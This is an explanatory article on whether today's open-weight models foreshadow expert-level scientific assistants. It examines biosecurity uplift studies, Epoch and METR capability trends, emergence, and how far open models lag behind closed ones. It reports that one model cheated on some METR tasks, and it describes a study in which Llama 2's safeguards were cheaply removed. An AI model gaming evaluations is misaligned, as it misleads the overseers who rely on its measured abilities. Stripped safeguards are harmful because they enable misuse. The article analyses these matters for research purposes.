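# From today's small open models to expert-level scientific assistants: how the extrapolation works and how far it holds

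## The argument and where it came from

The extrapolation from small open models to expert-level scientific assistants is an argument about how artificial intelligence spreads. Anyone can copy and run today's weak open models. According to this argument, within a few years people will have models on their ordinary computers that help with scientific work as well as a trained specialist would. Researchers and company executives presented early versions of this argument to lawmakers and the public in 2023, mostly as a warning about the misuse of biology, but the same logic applies to welcome uses such as medical research.

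The models in question are large language models, programs that produce text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Setting the weights through training is expensive, but afterwards anyone with a copy of them and a big enough machine can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). In 2023, people mostly called such models "open source".

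The main difference is who controls the model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told senators in July 2023 that a developer running its own model can monitor how people use it, alter it and cut off a user, but can do none of this once the weights are released (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Control is also much of the reason users like open weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists easier collaboration and the freedom to adapt a model among the advantages, and includes removable guardrails among the drawbacks.

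A local model is an open-weight model small enough to run on a computer that one person owns. Many open-weight models can be downloaded but are far too big for such a computer. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) calculates how much memory the weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, take up. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which at 16 bits (two bytes) each fill 350 gigabytes, while the leading AI chip of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3 was closed, but the same calculation works for any model. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released with open weights in 2023, has 70 billion weights and so needs 140 gigabytes at the same precision.

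Claims about how good a model is rest mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored by the share of correct answers. The frontier is the best performance publicly available on a given date, so it moves as better models are released. The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) similarly defined frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Price of Progress* that benchmarks may give a distorted picture of practical progress per dollar, because much of the improvement has come from models that cost more to run.

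### The four premises

With those terms in hand, the argument goes like this:

1. Frontier models will reach expert level in science. That is, on a stated kind of scientific task, their help will be as useful as a trained specialist's.
2. Open-weight models will reach the same level after a lag, the lag being the time between the first closed model to reach a score and the first open-weight model to reach it.
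3. The capability will then fit on hardware that individuals own.
4. People, including people with no scientific training, will be able to turn the help into results.

Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold. If frontier models stalled at the level of a good graduate student, open developers could still match that level, shrink the models to run on a laptop, and get them to people who use them well. Many people would then have a decent tutor, but nobody would have an expert-level assistant. Premise 1 can also hold for one kind of task, such as answering questions, and fail for another, such as planning a year of experiments, so it has to specify the task.

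Premise 2 depends on what developers choose to do as well as on what they can do. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones, and in 2026 AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on tests of cyber skills. These lags help predict when open models will reach a given level only if some developers keep releasing weights. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who testified alongside Amodei, told the senators that one immediate fix was to stop releasing large pretrained models. Had developers taken that advice, expert-level models could still have arrived, shrunk and proved useful, but people outside the companies could have used them only through services the developers controlled.

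Premise 3 fails if expert skill requires a model that nobody can run at home. But *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that frontier performance has so far reached consumer hardware within a year. Even if the premise fails, that might not slow many people down, because those who can't own the hardware can rent it, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year.

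Premise 4 is the easiest to take for granted. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a critique of the early evidence, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn calls the point at issue the "blocker principle", meaning that we should check whether lack of information is what stops people before we worry about what a model can tell them. The chief obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, which a better physics tutor doesn't provide. If missing knowledge makes up 0.1% of a project's difficulty, a perfect model removes only that 0.1%. Ordinary research has blockers too, such as the need for equipment and practical skill, and the months an experiment takes. *Bio hazards* (2026), a magazine article, reports that the latest models matched teams of leading specialists on a written test, but that 153 beginners in a laboratory trial did no significantly better with AI than with the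 internet alone.

Since the argument needs all four premises, their probabilities multiply:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Someone who gives each factor a probability of 80% must give the whole argument about 41%. The delays add, so the date when expert-level help becomes widespread is the date when frontier models can provide it, plus the lag from the frontier to a local model (which covers premises 2 and 3 together), plus the time people take to learn to use it. Two forecasters who disagree about only one of these terms can still give dates that are years apart.

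### What people said in 2023

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, gave the Senate one of the most cited early versions of the argument. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to study whether AI models could supply the steps of harmful biological work that require expert knowledge and can't be found through search engines or in textbooks. Amodei said that the tools of the time filled in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers added safeguards. Two to three years from the hearing meant July 2025 to July 2026.

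The same testimony also extrapolates from "the pace of progress". Amodei proposed measuring the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply that the product grows between almost sixfold and twentyfold a year, which compounds to anything from about 30-fold over two years to 8,000-fold over three. The testimony doesn't relate this product to the skill at issue, so a reader can't work out how much growth would supply one missing step.

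The next day, Anthropic published a little more in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which reports that the specialists spent more than 150 hours probing the company's model. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level, rarely in most areas but more often in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that the effect beyond what internet access already allowed was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and called for repeated experiments to compare models with a search engine. It withheld the underlying results because they were sensitive.

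Amodei's testimony contains only part of the four-premise argument. He states premise 1 in full, but premise 2 only as a condition: bad actors might repurpose open models "if powerful enough open-source models become available", or else steal a model or build their own. He doesn't mention home hardware. He more or less assumes premise 4 when he says that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out an attack. When members of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked about open models directly, Amodei said that those released so far carried relatively limited risks and that there was room for small and medium-sized ones, but he worried about the path they were on. Asked near the end what Congress should do first, he stressed how little time there was and gave 2025 and 2026 as dates for the biological risks, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". Bengio, asked about superhuman AI,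 said only that it might take a few years or a couple of decades.

Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to support the argument with observations. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a one-hour class exercise. ("Dual-use" means usable for good or for harm.) Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, asked chatbots for specialist biological information that could be misused. The chatbots included GPT-4, the best available at the time, and some open models. The groups obtained much relevant material, although the chatbots missed something that a specialist would have caught. Soice and colleagues conceded that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process, but concluded that such models will put dangerous capabilities within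 reach of people with little or no laboratory training. In their methods note, they described the work as "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

In a follow-up using open weights, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 participants one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2. One was Meta's release, with its safeguards, and the other was a copy whose safeguards other developers had removed. Removing them cost about $200, while training the original cost several million dollars. Participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in a neighbouring field. The organisers told them to state a harmful purpose openly in every request, so that Meta's version would respond as a future model with excellent safeguards would. It nearly always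 refused, while the altered copy nearly always tried to help.

No participant obtained everything needed, though one came close. The model invented references and facts, and participants lost a lot of time chasing them. Members of the research team, who could recognise and ignore wrong answers, got further much faster. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread dangerous capabilities however good the original safeguards were. In November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) described this possibility as a repeatedly cited reason for caution about open models.

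### The missing comparison group

Neither study had a group that used only the internet. This was 1a3orn's main criticism of them in *Propaganda or Science*. Without that group, the results couldn't show whether the chatbots helped people find anything they wouldn't have found with a search engine in the same hour. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (2023), a forum discussion of the critique, said that experiments with the missing comparison were already on the way.

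Gopal and colleagues answered this in their paper. They claimed that current models, "and especially future" ones, make a complex subject quicker to understand, and that people act differently when something looks easy. They did not claim that models provide information nobody could otherwise get.

1a3orn replied that if the claim is about future models, the experiment doesn't matter. Such a claim needs reasons to expect future models to have particular properties, and watching people struggle with Llama 2 doesn't supply them. If search engines had first appeared in 2020, someone could have made the same argument against them. A deeper complaint is that no result could have favoured open models, since the participants failed and the conclusion was still that later models would succeed.

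I̶t seems fair to say that the objection wins outright on 2023's models and only partly on later ones.

A missing baseline also weakens the forecast, because the baseline limits how much a better model can help. If beginners can get nine tenths of the way with the internet alone, even a flawless model can add only the last tenth. The points where people got stuck were recorded in the exercises, and invented references are at least a fault that a better model might not have.

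### Two readings of "foreshadow"

This dispute stems from an ambiguity about what it means for a weak model to foreshadow a strong one. It can mean that the weak model's partial successes are themselves the evidence, because a stronger model will nearly always get right a step that the weak model gets right some of the time. Some arithmetic supports this. As Anthropic pointed out, causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, and so does a useful experiment. A model can therefore look useless on a whole job when a fairly modest improvement on each step would let it succeed. If a job has ten steps and success on each is independent of the others, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the whole job in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%.

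That accounts for Amodei's "unreliably" but not his "incompletely". If the model never gets one of the ten steps right, the product of the success rates stays at zero however good it becomes at the other nine, and success on those nine is weak evidence that it will eventually get the tenth right.

The other meaning is that the prediction rests on a general trend, however the weak model performs. Epoch AI's capability index, for instance, combines many benchmarks into one number per model, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Only the best models count towards that trend, so a small model's half-right answers on a home computer don't affect it. Amodei's multiplication of chips, speed and algorithms is an argument of the same type. Anyone who relies on a trend can disregard Llama 2's invented references, but then has to show that a higher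 index score means more help with actual scientific work.

Gopal and colleagues used both ideas. They proposed to simulate future models by extrapolating from current performance towards greater completeness and accuracy, and they also appealed to the historical pattern of improvement in AI. The missing comparison group is a serious problem for the first argument, but the second does not depend on the results from the 17 participants.

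With local models, the prediction can also run in the opposite direction, from strong systems to weak ones. In a 2026 forecast, the blogger solresol describes capabilities appearing first in specialist systems, then in frontier models, then in open-weight models, and eventually on local graphics cards and ordinary office computers. On this view, the most advanced systems show what everyone else will have months or years later. Epoch AI estimates that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, but cautions that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. If that is right, a small model on a home computer mostly shows what the frontier could do last year, and the best closed model available now is the better guide to what small models will do next year.

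## How a capability trend is fitted and extended

If today's best closed model is a guide to what a home computer will run next year, a forecast for small models has to start with a forecast for the frontier. The forecaster chooses a measure of capability, fits a curve to the scores of past models, extends the curve to a later date and states how far off the forecast might be. The choice of measure matters because the same series of models can appear to improve slowly on one measure and quickly on another.

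### Percentage scores

Most benchmarks give a percentage, which can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so a straight line through percentages has to go wrong eventually. The usual substitute is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and x is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A 50% chance corresponds to x = 0, 90% to x = 2.2, 5% to x = −2.9 and 1% to x = −4.6. The forecaster assumes that x, rather than p, rises steadily with time.

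Suppose that successive frontier models gain 2.8 in log-odds a year on some task, starting from a success rate of 5%. They succeed 18% of the time after six months, 46% after a year and 78% after 18 months, and they reach 90% at about 22 months. The log-odds rise at the same rate throughout. But a straight line fitted to the success rate over only the first three months, when it rose from 5% to just under 10%, would not reach 90% until more than four and a half years after the start.

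Scores near zero are an even worse guide. At the same pace, a model with a 1% success rate would take about two and a half years to reach 90%, and one with a 0.01% rate would take about four. On a test of 100 questions, the first model will often score zero and the second nearly always will. A model that will never manage the task also scores zero, so a score of zero isn't enough to tell the three apart.

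### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is informative only while scores on it are climbing, which may take two years or less. Epoch AI's index, which combines many of them, can follow progress for longer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a:

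expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A fitting program finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The example above uses this formula with a benchmark steepness of 0.2 and ability rising by 14 points a year.

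The frontier has risen by those 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Epoch AI found that the frontier of non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Each figure is the slope of a straight line through the models that set a new record on release, 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models. At the slower pace, the climb from 5% to 90% on the example task would take more than four years instead of 22 months.

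Epoch AI sorted the models partly by date, counting every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning. The two slopes therefore cover different periods as well as different kinds of model, so we can't tell from them how much of the speed-up came from reasoning itself.

Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, extended to June 2026, reaches a score of about 144. Claude Fable 5 came out that month and scored 162.5, a level the line wouldn't have reached until the spring of 2029. Epoch AI fitted that line with models released as late as February 2025, so a forecaster working just before o1-mini appeared in September 2024 would have had less data and missed by more. Only five record-setting models were available then, and a straight line through them rises by only about 2 points a year, giving roughly 133 for June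 2026. o1-mini scored 136.6, exceeding that forecast within days.

Even with a prediction interval, the old line would have underestimated the reasoning model o1. Epoch AI computes a 90% interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of its scores and then adding the usual scatter of models around the line. For mid-December 2024, the top of the old line's interval was about 139, and o1 scored 142.7 that month. This interval covers only noise around a line whose slope stays the same. The chance that the slope will change has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how often it has changed before, and three and a half years of frontier models provide very few cases.

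The same method puts the frontier at about 170 at the start of 2027, with an interval from 166 to 176. When Epoch AI took its data on 1 September 2026, no model had beaten Fable 5 for nearly three months. This is weak evidence of slowing, since the frontier went longer without a new record in early 2025.

Some evidence also points to a second change of slope, upwards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, on an in-house version of Epoch AI's index. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI is recursive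 self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development. METR also disclosed, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Epoch AI's public scores offer a rough check. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from there to Fable 5. This is in line with METR's range, but it is weak evidence because it rests on three models, and because Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored slightly below Fable 5.

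A deeper problem is that a gain of 14 points on Epoch AI's index can't be translated into scientific work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that Epoch AI can combine so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the index to anything outside them, which makes the result harder to interpret. In November 2026 the two models at the top of the index were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the organisation's standard for an employee.

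### Time horizons

METR's answer to the problem of units is to measure models in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as its length. A model then gets six tries at each task, and a program scores the results. For each model METR fits this curve, where t is the length of the task:

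ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. The log-odds are zero, and p is therefore 50%, when t = 2^(α/β). This value of t is the model's time horizon. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If β is 0.6, a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people who were timed were new to the tasks, so two hours is the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, not the model's chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded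 at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR measures growth as a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every d days, then after T days it has grown by a factor of 2^(T/d). An exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a maximum, but rejected it because the data showed no slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so a tiny change in the data would greatly change the estimated maximum. This is a good reason not to estimate a maximum, but there may still be one.

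Doubling times depend on which models and tasks go into the fit. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and published the old and new estimates side by side. The last column here converts these estimates into growth per year.

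| Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Old set | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2019 | New set | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Old set | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | New set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |

For the whole period the change of tasks made almost no difference, but for the recent models it raised yearly growth by half.

Even a careful forecast of such a trend can soon look too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in mid-January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being over 40. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than half of the doublings Cotra had predicted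 for the whole year. However, the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

That interval makes a large difference to any extension. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in June 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2028 if it doubles every 197 days. The starting point is at least as uncertain as the doubling time. If the doubling time stays at 131 days and the starting point moves between the ends of the interval, the date ranges from July 2026 to November 2027.

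The estimates are this uncertain because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. Short tasks no longer help rank the best models. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, cites a 98% success rate on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes and calls for tasks that take between 16 hours and five days. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

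Cheating makes the horizon even harder to measure. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

METR published its next update on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that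 calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Most of science is closer to work that calls for judgment than to writing a program that a computer can check.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double appears more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, though it comes from a few people's attempts or, for some tasks, an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

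Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are harder for models over most of the range, but that difficulty barely rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. Some of the apparent progress in the years when the best models were in the 2-to-30-minute range was easy to achieve. METR's tasks only go up to about 30 hours. A forecast of month-long horizons depends on the relationship between length and difficulty holding beyond that, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should.

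### Whether weak models give warning

Fitting any of these curves requires models that have already made some progress on the measure. In 2022 and 2023 researchers argued over whether some abilities appear without such early progress. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. In their examples, accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. On three-digit addition, for instance, small versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, and the version with 13 billion weights was the first to do clearly better. If scientific skills behave like this, the scores of a weak model that runs on a laptop can't be used to predict when larger models will have them.

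Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the sharpness of these jumps came from the scoring. Marking a sum right only if every digit is right makes a smooth improvement look sudden. On a five-digit answer, raising the accuracy per digit from 60% to 95% raises the accuracy of the whole answer from 8% to 77%. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps mostly became gradual slopes. With larger test sets, they also found that small models were already doing slightly better than chance.

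The reply doesn't fully settle the matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a person who needs the right answer cares about the all-or-nothing score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also reports that some abilities stayed at chance until models reached a certain level of general skill at predicting text, even when those abilities were scored on a continuous scale. The choice of score explains many of the jumps, probably most, but a forecaster can't assume that every ability improves smoothly on some measure.

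Since then, the more useful work has been on detecting any slight ability that weak models have. The simplest way is to let the model try each problem tens of thousands of times. A success rate of one in 10,000 looks like zero on an ordinary test, but with that many attempts researchers can measure it and see whether it is growing. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used small models' rare successes to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion weights would write code. They made the prediction before training the model and came within 0.05 percentage points. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar forecast on programming exercises, made from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation.

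The method requires a quick way to check answers. A computer can run ten thousand attempts at a short program, but someone has to carry out a proposed experiment to find out whether it works. The model must also occasionally succeed at tasks it usually fails. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A model that scores 5% may have a small chance of success on every task, or it may reliably complete one task in twenty and fail the others. The S-curve does not distinguish between these two models, but only the first gives early signs of progress on the tasks it still mostly fails.

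Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of a task, lets weaker models rise above chance on that task, and that more fine-tuning data extends this to still weaker models. By tracking this shift, they could sometimes predict success in models without this fine-tuning, but only in those trained with up to four times as much computation.

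*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about a hundred existing public models from many families rather than training new ones. It showed that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences in the models' scores. Several skills thought to be emergent followed smooth S-curves when plotted against those abilities, and results from the weaker models were enough to predict those of the stronger ones. This is the best support for the idea that small open models can be used to predict how large ones will perform. But the prediction depends on model families following a common pattern, and a new kind of training can break that pattern, as reasoning models broke the old slope of Epoch AI's index.

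### ARC-AGI-3

The 2026 benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a severe test of all this. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and is scored on how efficiently it does so compared with people. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced the benchmark, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

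The score rose from 1% to 70% in eight months, a gain of about 5.5 in log-odds. At the worked example's steady rate of 2.8 a year, the same gain would take almost two years. The general trend would not have revealed this difference in speed. If the frontier had followed Epoch AI's trend line, it would have risen by only about 9 points between March and November, about as much as in the previous eight months. To turn those 9 points into a score, a forecaster also needs the benchmark's difficulty and steepness. When every model scores close to zero, the data provide no basis for estimating either, and any difficulty well above the current frontier fits equally well.

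Part of the jump may come from the scoring, as in the emergence dispute, since a model that solves a game by wandering around gets little credit for it. The software around the model also matters. The same GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so some of the ability that seemed to be missing in March may have been there but not brought out by the standard setup. Testing several setups is a simple precaution before treating a low score as a limit of the model.

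The only guide left was how quickly scores had risen on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% 18 months later, in November 2026. Someone who expected ARC-AGI-3 scores to rise at a similar pace would have underestimated the speed of progress, but by much less than someone who took a score under 1% to mean that success was many years away.

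## How far open-weight models trail the best closed models

Adding the lag to a forecast for frontier models gives a forecast for open-weight models. Researchers express the distance between open and closed models either in months (the lag) or in points (the score gap). On a chart of scores over time, with one line for the best closed model at each date and a lower line for the best open one, the lag is the horizontal distance between the lines and the score gap is the vertical distance.

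Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in the table Epoch AI published in May. GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) score slightly lower, at 150.0 and 150.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first closed model to score at least as high as K2.6, at 153.5. The lag was 153 days, or about five months. When K2.6 came out, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 6.1 points above it, at 157.7.

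Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The score gap rose to 7.8 points, while the lag went from 153 days to 156. A new closed model widens the score gap at once, but it doesn't change the date on which closed models first reached 151.6. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops.

Because of this sawtooth, a lag measured on release day always understates the average lag. If each leading open model arrives 64 days behind and stays in the lead among open models for 90 days, the average lag over that period is 64 + 90/2 = 109 days.

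The same lag in months also means a larger gap in points when the frontier moves faster. Four months of progress at 14 points a year is a bit under 5 points, but at twice that pace it is more than 9. Open developers could therefore cut the lag in months and still fall further behind in points. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3, Moonshot's next big release, lagged by about six months and at least four. That was fewer months than before, but thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now".

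### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI's headline result for January to May 2026 was an average score gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to climb 8 points, so the score gap seems to imply a lag about three months longer than the one reported.

Two of the three come from a lenient rule about what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To test this, it resampled its benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time and compared the two models within each resample. It treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, even if it lost in all the others. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the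 average lag rose to six months.

If the lenient rule treats K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which is 1.9 points ahead, K2.6's lag on release day drops from five months to 4.3. The lag is then counted from 10 December, the last day before GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro's score, instead of 17 November, the last day before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

The remaining month or so probably arises because the frontier advances in steps, while the figure of 14 points a year is the slope of a straight line. Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier from 150.2 to 153.5 in one step, passing K2.6's score of 151.6. A line with that slope running through Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed 151.6 about seven weeks earlier, around the start of October. Counting from then, K2.6 was 6.7 months behind on the day GPT-5.5 Pro came out, which is almost exactly what a gap of 7.8 points implies.

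Under the strict rule, a negligible difference in score can change the lag by months, which is a reason to use the lenient rule even though it may seem to favour open models. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.94, against 150.00 for GPT-5. Under the strict rule it had not overtaken GPT-5 and was eight months behind. With a tenth of a point more, it would have passed GPT-5, the next model to catch would have been GPT-5 Pro, and the lag would have been six months. Epoch AI's interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so a difference of a tenth of a point is not meaningful.

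Someone who extends the 14-point trend and then adds a lag should use six or seven months, because both the trend and that lag are based on best estimates. The four-month figure measures how far back the best closed models were clearly no better than today's open models.

If the best open model scores 50% on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, as in the earlier worked example, a closed model 8 points ahead would score 83%.

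In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months and the average score gap at about 7 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one covers five months.

### Estimates from other measures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the most recent estimates, using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it was released.

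The lag shows no steady trend across Raschka's older examples. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was 71 days behind, about as far as K3.1 Pro was more than two years later. In between, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses METR's time horizons to estimate the lag at about 4.4 months. With closed models' horizons doubling every 5.5 months, the best closed model should handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open one. That factor is small compared with the uncertainty in the horizons, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than a factor of 12. Mozilla also fitted a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the horizons are too uncertain for the difference between the rates to be reliable.

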